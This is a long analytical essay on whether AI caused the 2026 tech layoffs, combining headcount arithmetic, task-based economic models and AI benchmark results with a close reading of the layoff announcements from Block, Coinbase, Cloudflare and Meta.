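Rachitsky (2026) gave a less encouraging account in November, concluding in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers had stalled. The two findings may not conflict, because his data covered openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide as well as US hiring. He also found that demand for product managers was rising while demand for designers was at a record low. It would be odd for demand to diverge like this if employers had started to merge these jobs into a single "builder" role.

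The work has changed much more than the job title. Simon Willison, a software engineer for 27 years, says the past year changed his work more than all the earlier years combined. He was a guest on the podcast where Cherny had made his prediction nine months earlier, and his episode, *Coding is solved* (Rachitsky, 2026), takes its title from Cherny's claim.

The work left for engineers is close to what Eadicicco described in May. The September essay *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) describes agents as very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing and deploying it. Its author expects them to catch up because he sees no reason they couldn't learn those tasks. If he is right, the part of the job that Eadicicco thought only a person could do will keep shrinking.

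Writing more code with AI doesn't necessarily make a company more productive, either. Chelsea Troy, a Senior Staff Software Engineer at Mozilla, discussed this with Lorica (2026) in late November, in *The Real Impact of AI on the Developer Job Market*.

Cherny has therefore been wrong about the title so far, but largely right that writing code by hand would become a smaller part of the job. He said only that the change would "start", so he could claim to be right about almost any outcome.

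The other forecasts in the article were less specific. Priest thought there might be "some job disruption on the horizon", and by the end of November AI-attributed cuts announced in 2026 had nearly tripled, to 142,393. That doesn't contradict his remark that most companies weren't making mass layoffs, since a few large employers can account for most of the cuts.

Ramakrishnan had the gloomiest view, that AI would start with the most junior workers and keep moving up. In software, it looks plausible that AI is starting with junior workers, since Tech Times UK reported a 20% fall in young developers' employment. But senior roles were leading the recovery in job listings, so a move up to senior workers doesn't look plausible yet.

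## Calculating when automated tasks cost jobs

Nitin Seth, a consultant, told CNN that a company can't make one person out of a quarter of four others. That is a real obstacle, but some companies can get around it, and simple arithmetic helps show which ones.

### Headcount, output and hours

The number of people an employer needs for a given kind of work depends on three quantities:

headcount = output × hours per unit ÷ hours per worker

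Output is the amount of work the employer needs done in a period, such as the number of invoices it processes in a week. Hours per unit is the time people, not software, spend on each unit. Hours per worker is how long each person works in the same period.

Suppose the firm with three accounts clerks handles 600 invoices a week, and each invoice takes 12 minutes of a clerk's time. That makes 120 hours of work, enough for three clerks on 40-hour weeks. Entering an invoice in the ledger takes 4 of the 12 minutes. If software does this step, the clerks' work falls to 80 hours, enough for two clerks.

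Task automation lowers the hours per unit, but a clerk can also lose her job because output falls. If orders fall and the firm receives only 400 invoices a week, it again has 80 hours of work and needs two clerks, with no AI involved. Blaming AI for that layoff would be AI washing. If the firm instead dismisses a clerk to pay for AI that does none of her work, the other two still have 120 hours of work between them, so they must each work 60 hours a week or leave some of the work undone.

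The firm could also buy the software and keep all three clerks by shortening their week to 26 hours and 40 minutes. It would save nothing on wages unless it cut their pay.

### Seth's four people

Four people working 40 hours a week supply 160 hours. If AI takes over a quarter of each job, it frees 10 hours per person, or 40 in all. That is one full-time equivalent, the hours one full-time worker supplies. If each of the four can do any of the remaining work, three people can cover those 120 hours, and the employer can cut one job.

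If the four are instead a lawyer, a recruiter, a payroll clerk and a sales representative, each has 30 hours of work left that the others can't do, so the company can't cut any of them. It has still freed 40 hours, but they are spare hours spread across four people. Seth's claim holds for this company but not for one with four interchangeable clerks.

To keep all four people busy on the same kind of work for the same hours, output has to rise by a third, because 160 is a third more than 120. In general, if AI saves a share *s* of the hours per unit, output must grow to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level. Output must rise by 11% if AI saves 10% of the hours, and double if it saves half.

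These figures assume that nobody has to check what the AI does. If checking takes 5% of the team's original hours, the net saving falls from 25% to 20%, or 32 hours a week. The remaining 128 hours are slightly too many for three people, who would each have to work an extra 2 hours and 40 minutes a week. Output would then have to rise by 25% to keep all four busy.

In a team of 40, the same net saving per person frees 320 hours, or eight full-time equivalents. If the employer can pool only half of those hours, it can cut four jobs, and the other 160 hours remain as spare time for people it still needs. Pooling half the hours in the team of four would free only 16, too few to cut a job.

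| Team | Net hours freed per week | Hours the employer can pool | Full-time jobs it can cut | Output growth needed to keep everyone busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people, no checking | 40 | 40 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 people, no checking | 40 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 4 people, 5% checking | 32 | 32 | 0 | 25% |
| 40 people, no checking | 400 | 200 | 5 | 33% |
| 40 people, 5% checking | 320 | 320 | 8 | 25% |
| 40 people, 5% checking | 320 | 160 | 4 | 25% |

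Large teams doing similar work are therefore where task automation can most easily cost jobs, because small savings add up to whole positions.

If output doesn't grow, Seth's figure of 20% to 25% higher productivity allows a staff cut of at most about 17% to 20%, though it is easy to misread as 20% to 25%. A worker who produces 25% more per hour needs 20% less time for each unit, since 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. A client with 40 staff could therefore cut at most eight jobs after a 25% gain.

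### Whether the remaining work can move

Pooling only works if someone else can take over what is left of a person's job. That may be simple for invoices but hard for a lawyer's cases or a sales representative's customers. Reorganising work also takes effort, even when colleagues have the right skills.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that firms bundle into tasks and then into jobs. Narrow jobs let people specialise, but they also create coordination costs because work passes between people more often.

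AI can change this trade-off by doing several consecutive steps, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. Suppose software can read invoices and prepare payments well, but a clerk is better at the matching in between. If she does the matching, the work changes hands twice. To avoid those handovers, the firm might let the software do all three steps, even though it matches less accurately. People may therefore lose some tasks they do better than AI, and a task in the middle of a chain is at greater risk than one at the end.

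### Whether cheaper work brings in more of it

Economists study how technology affects employment using task models, which describe production as a collection of tasks that people or machines can do. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. Entering an invoice is routine, while settling a dispute with a supplier takes problem-solving and complex communication.

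Modern AI learns from examples, so it can draft a credit memo without anyone writing down the rules for a good one. The distinction between routine and non-routine work is therefore a poorer guide to what software can do than it was in 2003. But economists still use the idea that technology affects jobs through the tasks in them.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed this into a more general model. The model places all tasks on a line, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the tasks up to some point on the line, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point, so machines take over tasks people used to do.

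Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, describes two opposing effects of shifting tasks from workers to machines. It reduces employment opportunities for the people who did those tasks, but it also lowers costs, which makes the economy more productive and can raise demand for labour elsewhere. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers. If software costs almost as much as the clerks it replaces, it displaces as many people as very cheap software would but creates hardly any savings to pass on to customers.

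Whether a single company cuts jobs depends on whether lower costs bring in enough extra business. In the example with a net saving of 20%, if wages were the company's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its price would fall by 20%, and sales would have to rise by 25% to preserve every job. If wages were half its costs, the price would fall by only 10%, but sales would still have to rise by 25%. The company also has to pay for the AI, which leaves less room to cut the price.

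For some work, lower costs hardly change how much there is to do. A firm doesn't receive more invoices because it can process them cheaply. By contrast, a software company with a long list of features that customers want is more likely to use the hours that automation frees to build them.

Bank tellers are a common example of growing demand saving jobs. CCIA's *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026) cites research by the economist James Bessen, which found that the number of tellers grew from around 500,000 to nearly 600,000 between the 1980s and 2010, as US banks installed about 400,000 cash machines. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling financial products and helping customers with complicated requests.

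CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, uses this history to argue for "informed optimism" about AI. But the increase took place over decades in which the US workforce also grew, so it doesn't show that cash machines created teller jobs. Teller numbers then fell in the 2010s, which CCIA attributes to mobile banking. In the formula, cash machines reduced the hours per customer visit, while mobile banking reduced the number of visits, and with it the need for tellers to do their remaining tasks.

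### Whether AI does the task that was holding things up

Extra demand saves jobs only if the company can produce more. Suppose two analysts at a bank together draft ten credit memos a week, one loan officer approves them, and AI halves the drafting time. If the officer can't approve more than ten memos a week, the bank makes no more loans and needs only one analyst. If the officer has time to approve twenty and borrowers are waiting, drafting was the bottleneck, and the bank can double its lending and keep both analysts busy.

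Quality can create bottlenecks too. The blogger aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe's steps. A cook who gets nine steps out of ten right may still ruin the dish. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed a space shuttle in 1986. The idea comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer.

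Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the O-ring model to the tasks within a job. They assume that task qualities multiply, and that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks machines don't do.

As a simplified example, suppose a worker has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of her week that she spends on it. Output is the product of the two qualities, so if she splits the week evenly, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Now a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.4. She can spend the whole week on the other and do it at a quality of 1, so output rises to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. The employer gets 60% more output, even though the machine does its task worse than she did, because she can concentrate on the other one.

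In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the value of automating one task depends on which others a firm automates, so looking at tasks one at a time can be misleading. A firm may also have to automate several tasks together or none at all, so its decisions can change suddenly even when the technology improves gradually. Workers' income can rise under partial automation in the model, because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

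Measures of AI exposure estimate how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, usually by adding up the exposure of individual tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude from the model that many of these measures will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The same criticism applies to McKinsey's figure of 57% of work hours if anyone reads it as a forecast of job losses.

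However, some workers can lose their jobs even when those who remain earn more. In the two-task example, 25 workers with machines produce as much as 40 did without them. If demand doesn't grow, the employer can cut 15 jobs and pay the other 25 workers more. Workers also lose the protection of the remaining task if a machine becomes able to do it.

### The study behind the 14% figure

One widely repeated statistic seems to show how much of a job AI has to automate before employment falls. Murray reports in *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the share of a company's workers in a role falls by about 14% when AI can perform most of the job's tasks, but that employment in the role can grow when AI affects only a few. CCIA repeated both claims in its article on bank tellers.

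The figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), a study of publicly traded companies between 2014 and 2023 that used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings. It did not measure whether AI could do most of a job. The researchers first looked for employees whose profiles described building AI applications for their employer, such as a JPMorgan worker who mentioned forecasting fraud in car, card and home lending. A language model extracted more than a million such uses of AI.

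The team then compared the wording of these uses with about 20,000 task descriptions in a US government database and counted the closest 5% of pairs as matches. A task's exposure was the share of a company's AI applications that matched it. As a check, the team looked at later job postings and found that companies asked less often for the skills connected with exposed tasks, which suggests that AI was replacing human work on those tasks.

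For each role in each company, Hampole and colleagues calculated the average exposure of the role's tasks and its concentration, meaning how unevenly the exposure was distributed among them. They adjusted both numbers for how many AI applications the company had. A job with four equally important tasks has an average exposure of 25% if each task's exposure is 25%, or if one task's is 100% and the others' is zero. Exposure is much more concentrated in the second case, so the worker can shift her time to the three tasks with no exposure.

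In their model, the change in employment in a role has roughly this form:

change in employment ≈ −*a* × average exposure + *b* × concentration + effect of the company's growth + economy-wide effects

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers that the researchers estimated from the data. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the two extremes with automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators by doing most of their job, and software that files expense reports for academic economists, who have many other tasks.

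These effects are hard to estimate because companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't. Hampole and colleagues dealt with this by using data on where companies had hired in the past. Between 2005 and 2009, for example, the bank BNY Mellon hired heavily from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while its competitor State Street hired mostly from New England. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank that already hired there would find AI easier to adopt, for reasons that had little to do with its business prospects.

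With this method, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced a role's share of employment within a company by about 14.5% over five years. (A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average.) The same increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5% when average exposure stayed the same. A role that rose by one standard deviation on both measures would therefore still have lost roughly 7% of its share. The 14% figure compares more and less exposed roles, and doesn't depend on a threshold at which AI could do "most" of a role's tasks.

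The size of the effect also depends on the method. Simpler estimates that leave out the hiring histories give a fall of 5.7% to 8.7% and a gain from concentration of less than 2%. The direction was the same in every version, so it is more trustworthy than the 14% figure.

Growth at the companies that adopted AI offset much of the loss. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption raised a company's employment growth by 6.8 percentage points over five years. After accounting for this growth, the researchers found that the highest-paid roles, which were among the most exposed, had slightly increased their share of total employment. Business and financial occupations still lost about 2%. Food preparation jobs lost more, although AI did little of their work, because their employers rarely adopted it and grew more slowly.

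The study has several limits as evidence about the layoffs of 2026:

- It left out computer and mathematical occupations, because these workers often build or maintain the AI. That excludes software engineers, the main example in the CNN article.
- It compared roles with one another, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment overall.
- It covered only publicly traded companies, and detected only AI that they had developed themselves. LinkedIn also over-represents younger people and professionals.
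- Its data end in 2023, before most companies had made much use of generative AI.

The last of these may matter most. Lawrence Schmidt, one of the researchers, told Murray that generative AI could take on a wider range of tasks and leave fewer for people to move to. Average exposure would then rise and concentration would fall, and in the study both changes reduce employment in the role. Schmidt also thought that generative AI might make everyone more productive, which would tend to raise employment.

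### The share of work that AI can do

The worked examples held AI's share of each job at a quarter, but the real share has been rising, very fast in some kinds of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects included animations, architectural plans, product designs and data analyses, and half had taken the freelancer at least 11.5 hours.

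Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the freelancer. An agent gets no credit for work that is nearly right, even if a person could finish it in ten minutes.

In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

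Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But employers can do the same, so estimates of how much work AI could take over should include these improvements.

The headcount formula can be applied with this rate to a design studio whose commissions resemble the projects in the index. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, so the share of projects is a rough guide to the share of hours. A studio with 40 staff would have needed 39 when AI could complete 2.5% of its projects. At 41.3%, it would need about 24, unless it brought in 70% more business to keep all 40. Pooling would also be fairly easy, because each project stands alone and one animator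 can usually take over another's next commission.

This leaves out checking, which could use up much of the saving. The studio wouldn't know in advance which four in ten projects the AI would get right, so someone would have to examine all of them. AI isn't yet a reliable substitute for that person. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

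The studio would also have to pay for the AI. The center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 from a freelancer. The studio might save very little on small commissions.

Most jobs also include work that the index leaves out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people, physical work, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end software development because their web-based platform couldn't easily evaluate it. So an AI that completes 41.3% of these projects can't necessarily do 41.3% of an employee's job, let alone replace 41.3% of employees.

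The research organisation Epoch AI ran a test that comes closer to a job, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Someone still has to find and repair what the AI got wrong, which may take more than a third of the original time, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could manage with a third of its staff.

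Estimates of the pace of improvement also differ. MIT Sloan described research in which AI's success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The researchers estimated that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On the Remote Labor Index, the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in about a year, a pace that would halve it in roughly a year and a half.

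The share is changing so quickly that the date of a layoff matters. Employers who cut jobs in April 2026 did not have the AI that scored 41.3% in November. Before Fable 5's result, the best published score on the index was 4.17%. An employer that eliminated whole jobs of this kind in April because of AI was either getting much better results than the index recorded or counting on AI that didn't exist yet.

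## Reading employers' layoff announcements

Many employers who cut jobs in April 2026 named AI as the reason, even though AI could rarely finish whole projects on its own, so their claims about what it was doing deserve a close look.

A listed US company usually explains a big layoff in several places. The chief executive writes to staff and often publishes the email. The company files a Form 8-K, the notice that US regulators require after certain major events. If results are due, executives also take questions from analysts on a call. The explanations don't always match, so it is worth comparing them with these questions in mind:

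1. Does the employer name work that AI does now, or only work it expects AI to do?
2. Which jobs went? If software enters the invoices, the firm should be losing clerks and not recruiters.
3. What other reasons did the employer give?
4. How is the business doing?
5. Does AI do the work of the people who left, or did the employer only want their pay for its AI budget?

The three companies that Eadicicco named in her CNN article, Block, Coinbase and Cloudflare, all explained their cuts in enough detail to try this.

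### Who was in the April count

| Company | Announced | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Extra output needed from each remaining worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (payments, including Square and Cash App) | 26 February | more than 4,000 | about 40% | 67% |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency exchange) | 5 May | about 700 | 14% | 16% |
| Cloudflare (internet security and networks) | 7 May | about 1,100 | 20% | 25% |

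The last column shows how much more each remaining worker would have to produce for the company to get as much done as before.

None of these companies announced its cuts in April. Eadicicco mentioned them alongside the 49,000 cuts that employers had attributed to AI by the end of that month, but Coinbase and Cloudflare announced theirs too late to be included in that total. Cloudflare announced its layoffs on the day Challenger published the April report. If Challenger counted both companies' layoffs as AI cuts, they were in May's figure of 38,579 and made up less than 5% of it.

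Only Block's cuts could have been in the 49,000. They may have made up most of the AI-attributed cuts in February, which totaled only about 4,700.

The employers behind the 21,490 job cuts attributed to AI in April are harder to identify. Blumenfeld named no company in the April report. The report gave AI as the main reason for cuts in only one industry, chemicals, which announced 101 that month. Technology companies announced 33,361, enough to account for the whole AI figure, and Andy Challenger said they were often citing AI.

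Meta is the most obvious candidate for a large share of April's AI-attributed cuts, because its finance chief was already talking to investors about a leaner company on 29 April. If Challenger counted all 8,000 of Meta's layoffs in April and attributed them to AI, they made up 37% of the month's AI-attributed cuts, and without them closings would have been the top reason. AI may therefore have ranked first only because of Meta, whose executives talked more about paying for AI than about AI doing people's work.

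### Whether AI was already doing the work

Cloudflare's founders, Prince and Zatlyn, announced the layoffs in an email to staff. They wrote in *Building for the future* that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months and that employees ran thousands of AI agent sessions a day.

An increase of 600% means seven times as much, but the founders didn't explain what they were counting or how much AI the company had used before. A team that goes from one experiment a week to seven has also increased its use by 600%. Even an exact figure would measure how much people used AI, not how much of their work it did. The email listed departments where staff used agents, including engineering, human resources, finance and marketing, but it didn't name any task that agents had taken over.

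Cloudflare's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed the same day, lists the "expected benefits" of AI tools among the things that might not work out. Companies add warnings like this to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it isn't an admission of doubt, but it does mean that some of the gains were still a forecast.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive, was more specific when analysts questioned him on Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said that the people who write code and the people who talk to customers had become far more productive, especially over the previous six months, so Cloudflare no longer needed many of the roles that had supported them.

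Two weeks later, Prince gave a different explanation in The Wall Street Journal. Angelo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* that he called most of the people he had laid off "measurers". Prince argued that AI could now measure what goes on in an organisation better than the best employees could.

These explanations describe different ways of losing a job. On the call, Prince said AI helped engineers and salespeople, who then needed less support. A salesperson might use AI to draft a contract she once sent to the legal department, so a lawyer loses work to a colleague who uses AI. In the newspaper, he said AI did the measurers' own work, which is much closer to job replacement. Both could be true of different people at Cloudflare. But even if AI can measure an organisation, Prince's statements don't establish that it was already closing the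 company's books or running its audits when the staff left.

Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, also made a claim about the present, telling shareholders that "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to build and run a company (Kurtenbach, 2026, for the Associated Press). He added that "we're already seeing it internally" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that Block had invested heavily in AI and built its own tool, Goose.

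Block was cutting its workforce by 40%, which makes his claim hard to accept as a full explanation. To keep output level, the remaining employees would have to produce two-thirds more. Nitin Seth, who had good reason to present his clients' results favorably, claimed gains of at least 20% to 25%. Programmers might gain much more than that from AI, but the cut covered the whole company, not only programmers.

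The layoffs were also fast. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* reported that most would take place in the first quarter, which ended less than five weeks after the letter. That left little time to hand over work to software, so either AI was already doing the work, or Block had to drop some of it and spread the rest among the remaining employees.

Dorsey's letter suggests that Block planned to drop some lower-priority projects. SiliconANGLE reported that he wanted to concentrate resources on the company's highest-priority initiatives. In the headcount formula, dropping projects reduces output, which would let Block employ fewer people even if AI saved no time.

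Coinbase gave the clearest examples of tasks that had changed. *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said engineers now used AI to finish in days what had taken a team weeks. It also reports that nontechnical staff were writing code and that the company was automating many of its workflows. These are all examples of task automation. After a 14% cut, each remaining employee would need to produce only about 16% more to keep total output the same, so AI could account for the cut if Armstrong's examples are typical.

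Armstrong also planned for Coinbase to create "AI-native pods", some with only one person, who would direct AI agents and cover the work of an engineer, a designer and a product manager. If the pods work, two of those three people may lose their jobs while the third uses AI to do parts of all three. But the pods were a plan for how Coinbase would work after the layoffs, so they can't have already made 700 people unnecessary.

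### Which jobs went

Cloudflare's cuts affected nearly every team. On the earnings call, chief financial officer Thomas Seifert said the only real exception was salespeople with quotas, few of whom were cut. Prince later gave a narrower account. Angelo reported that the employees Prince called "measurers" worked in middle management, finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts as income). The company had kept its "builders", such as engineers, and Prince thought "sellers" were relatively safe too.

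This pattern is odd if the jobs most exposed to AI should go first. Companies have used AI most in software engineering. Angelo cited Anthropic research that found AI could in theory do most of the tasks in finance, legal and management jobs, which seems to support Prince, but the same research found that AI could also do most of the tasks of engineers and sales representatives.

Customer demand is a better explanation, because Cloudflare can sell more software but has no use for more audits. Prince told investors that Cloudflare would keep hiring, and he wrote in the newspaper that it had a record number of open positions in "areas that drive growth". Few of the people it laid off could fill them, since an auditor can't easily take over an engineer's work.

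"Measurers" is also a broad category. A middle manager settles disagreements and decides who works on what, and a company lawyer negotiates contracts. AI that tracks performance in great detail would do only part of either job, so someone would still have to do the rest. The description is more convincing for internal auditors, because they mostly check records.

Coinbase cut the jobs of "pure managers", who supervise others and do little else. Armstrong instead wanted "player-coaches", who would lead a team and do some of its work. Each leader would have at least 15 people reporting to them, with no more than five layers below Armstrong.

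A company can cut many management jobs without any AI by having each manager supervise more people. Suppose it has 3,000 staff who aren't managers. It needs 300 managers if each supervises 10 people, but only 200 if each supervises 15. It can then cut 100 managers, as long as the rest can cope with larger teams.

Other employers were also giving managers more people to supervise. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited Gallup figures showing that the average manager supervised 12.1 people, up from 10.9 in 2024. Armstrong argued that layers of management "slow things down and create coordination tax", an argument executives could have made at any time in the past fifty years.

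AI may still have contributed. If one person with agents can do what an engineer, a designer and a product manager used to do together, there are fewer handovers and less for a manager to coordinate. Demirer and colleagues describe this kind of saving in their model of chained tasks. The managers' jobs would then disappear because their teams had shrunk, even though AI did hardly any managing.

Some of the people Block laid off had been working on AI. Estrada (2026), in *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job*, wrote about a woman whom the company hired to build AI and dismissed within weeks. Block seems to have chosen a much smaller size first and then worked out whom to keep. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that tools improved so quickly that Block stopped needing a role it had just filled.

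### Other reasons and the state of the business

Coinbase openly gave a reason besides AI. In its 8-K, Coinbase (2026) said the plan was meant to manage operating expenses "in response to current market conditions" and to optimise its operations for "the AI era". Armstrong also began with the market in his email to staff, where he wrote, "Two forces are converging at the same time" (Markets Media, *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%*, 2026).

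The market had been bad for Coinbase. The crypto news site The Block (unrelated to Dorsey's company) reported in *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026) that Coinbase lost $667 million in the last quarter of 2025, after making a profit in the quarter before. Its profit for the whole year was $1.26 billion, down 51% from 2024.

Some of the 700 would probably have lost their jobs without AI, because Coinbase had just made a large quarterly loss and had good reason to cut costs. But Armstrong insisted that the company had plenty of capital and could "weather any storm", so it wasn't forced to cut as many jobs as it did. The announcement doesn't divide the 700 between AI and cost-cutting, and Challenger's table can't, because it lists only one reason per cut. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) described the evidence on such layoffs as a mix of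 automation, cost-cutting and market pressure, and Coinbase fits that description well.

Cloudflare was growing when it announced 1,100 job cuts. Cloudflare (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $639.8 million, up 34% from a year earlier. It had also been adding staff. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had 5,156 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and by the end of March it had 5,483 employees. If both figures count the same types of worker, Cloudflare added more than 300 people during the quarter.

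Cloudflare still lost $62 million on its operations that quarter under standard accounting rules, compared with $53.2 million a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Seifert said the fall came partly from customers moving from free to paid services, which shifts costs from one line of the accounts to another. A company that loses money has some reason to want a smaller payroll, even when its sales are growing quickly.

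Prince and Zatlyn told staff that the layoffs were "not a cost-cutting exercise". The severance terms give this some support, at least for 2026. Departing employees would get the equivalent of their full base pay until the end of the year, and Cloudflare expected to spend $105 million to $110 million in cash on notice, severance and benefits, or close to $100,000 per person. It would therefore save very little on salaries until 2027, but would then keep saving for as long as it left the jobs unfilled.

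Block looked healthier than Coinbase. Dorsey called 2025 "a strong year", and Sharecast News (2026) reported that the company's gross profit growth rate had more than doubled between the first quarter and the fourth. A sudden fall in business is therefore an unlikely cause of its layoffs.

But Block had been shrinking and reorganising before it gave AI as the reason. Bloomberg reported that it had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged, and had made repeated job cuts, often tied to annual performance reviews. The letter also gave aims that have little to do with AI, such as a flatter structure and clearer accountability. So even in a good year Block had other reasons to employ fewer people, though its earlier cuts don't explain why it suddenly laid off 40% of its staff. Judging whether Block was overstaffed, and relabelled the correction as AI, would take evidence from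 before the layoff.

### Cuts that pay for AI

Announcements often use a phrase like "our AI strategy" both for layoffs that AI made possible and for layoffs that pay for it.

Suppose the accounts clerk earns $60,000 a year. Her firm buys AI software for $15,000 that handles invoices from start to finish, lets her go and saves $45,000. AI made this cut possible. Now suppose the firm instead lets her go to free up $60,000 to build a chatbot it can sell to its customers, and her colleagues enter her invoices by hand. This cut pays for an AI product that does none of her work.

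Two hypotheticals can tell the cases apart. If AI cost nothing, the firm with the invoice software would still have dismissed the clerk, and would have saved even more, but the firm with the chatbot would have kept her, because it dismissed her only to pay for AI. If AI couldn't process invoices, the first firm would have kept her and the second would still have dismissed her.

Meta's explanation to investors fits the case of the chatbot firm, because Susan Li, its finance chief, talked about offsetting the cost of investments. That reason would make sense even if no AI at Meta could do any of the tasks of the 8,000 people laid off. Angelo reported that the layoffs covered 10% of the company's workers and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, warned staff in a memo that in the AI age "success isn't a given". His warning is a reason to spend heavily on AI, but it doesn't identify any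 work that AI had taken over.

Meta was also changing how people worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Meta's new applied engineering team had 50 employees for each manager, a ratio that would be hard to sustain without very independent staff or a lot of help from software. Some of the 8,000 may therefore have lost their jobs because AI changed the work, and others because of what AI cost.

In June, *Is A.I. Replacing Tech Workers or Providing an Excuse for Job Cuts?* (Huang, 2026) put the combined cuts at Meta, Coinbase and Block at about 13,000 jobs. All three companies had partly blamed AI for the cuts. Meta accounted for about six in ten of the jobs, so a reader who took the 13,000 as people whose work AI now does would be relying mostly on Meta, whose finance chief had given a different explanation.

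On Cloudflare's earnings call, Adam Borg, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, said AI coding agents were becoming very expensive for companies to use and asked how far the layoffs were meant to offset that cost. Prince replied that Cloudflare's AI costs had risen, but not nearly as much as some other companies'. He said Cloudflare ran many models on its own computers and sent simple requests to cheaper ones, at "essentially no marginal cost".

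He didn't say whether the layoffs would help pay for the rest. Another analyst, Saket Kalia of Barclays, asked how the changes would affect operating expenses, and Seifert answered mainly about profit margins on different products. If Prince was right about the costs, Cloudflare had less need than Meta to free up money by cutting payroll, and the severance terms meant the cuts would save little in 2026. The budget explanation is therefore weaker for Cloudflare, though the company never ruled it out.

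The distinction is less clear when the AI that a company pays for is the same AI its staff use. If Cloudflare dismissed an auditor and spent part of her salary on agents to do audits, it would be both automating her work and using her pay to fund AI. If the agents couldn't do the audits, the company would have to hire someone again or accept worse audits. Meta doesn't run that risk with workers it dismissed only to fund data centres, because it never needed AI to do their jobs.

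### After the layoffs

A company's later actions are often better evidence than its announcement. Armstrong made Coinbase's plans fairly easy to check by giving numbers: at most five layers of management below him, at least 15 people reporting to each leader, and some one-person teams. If Coinbase has few one-person teams a year later but far fewer managers, the reorganisation will have mattered more than the agents. Dorsey's clearest number was a headcount of just under 6,000, which Block could reach by laying people off whether or not its AI tools worked.

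Cloudflare had 4,700 employees at the end of June, down 783 since March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare shares jump 18% on revenue beat and raised full-year outlook* (2026). The remaining departures were due by the end of September. Restructuring and other charges came to $150.7 million in the second quarter, slightly more than Cloudflare had expected the whole plan to cost. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges, was 13.8%, down from 14.1% a year earlier, so the smaller workforce hadn't yet made the company more profitable by that measure.

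MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $782.5 million, up 39% from a year earlier, the fastest growth in nearly four years. Revenue was also 22% higher than in the first quarter, before the layoffs.

Cloudflare kept growing after losing a large part of its support staff, as Prince had predicted, and that counts in his favour. But revenue is a slow and indirect test of whether AI took over the work. At the end of March, customers had already signed contracts worth about $1.6 billion in revenue over the following year, and the company had kept the people who sell and build its products. Auditors and lawyers mostly prevent problems. If AI did their work badly, the result might be an accounting error or a poor contract that nobody noticed for a year or two.

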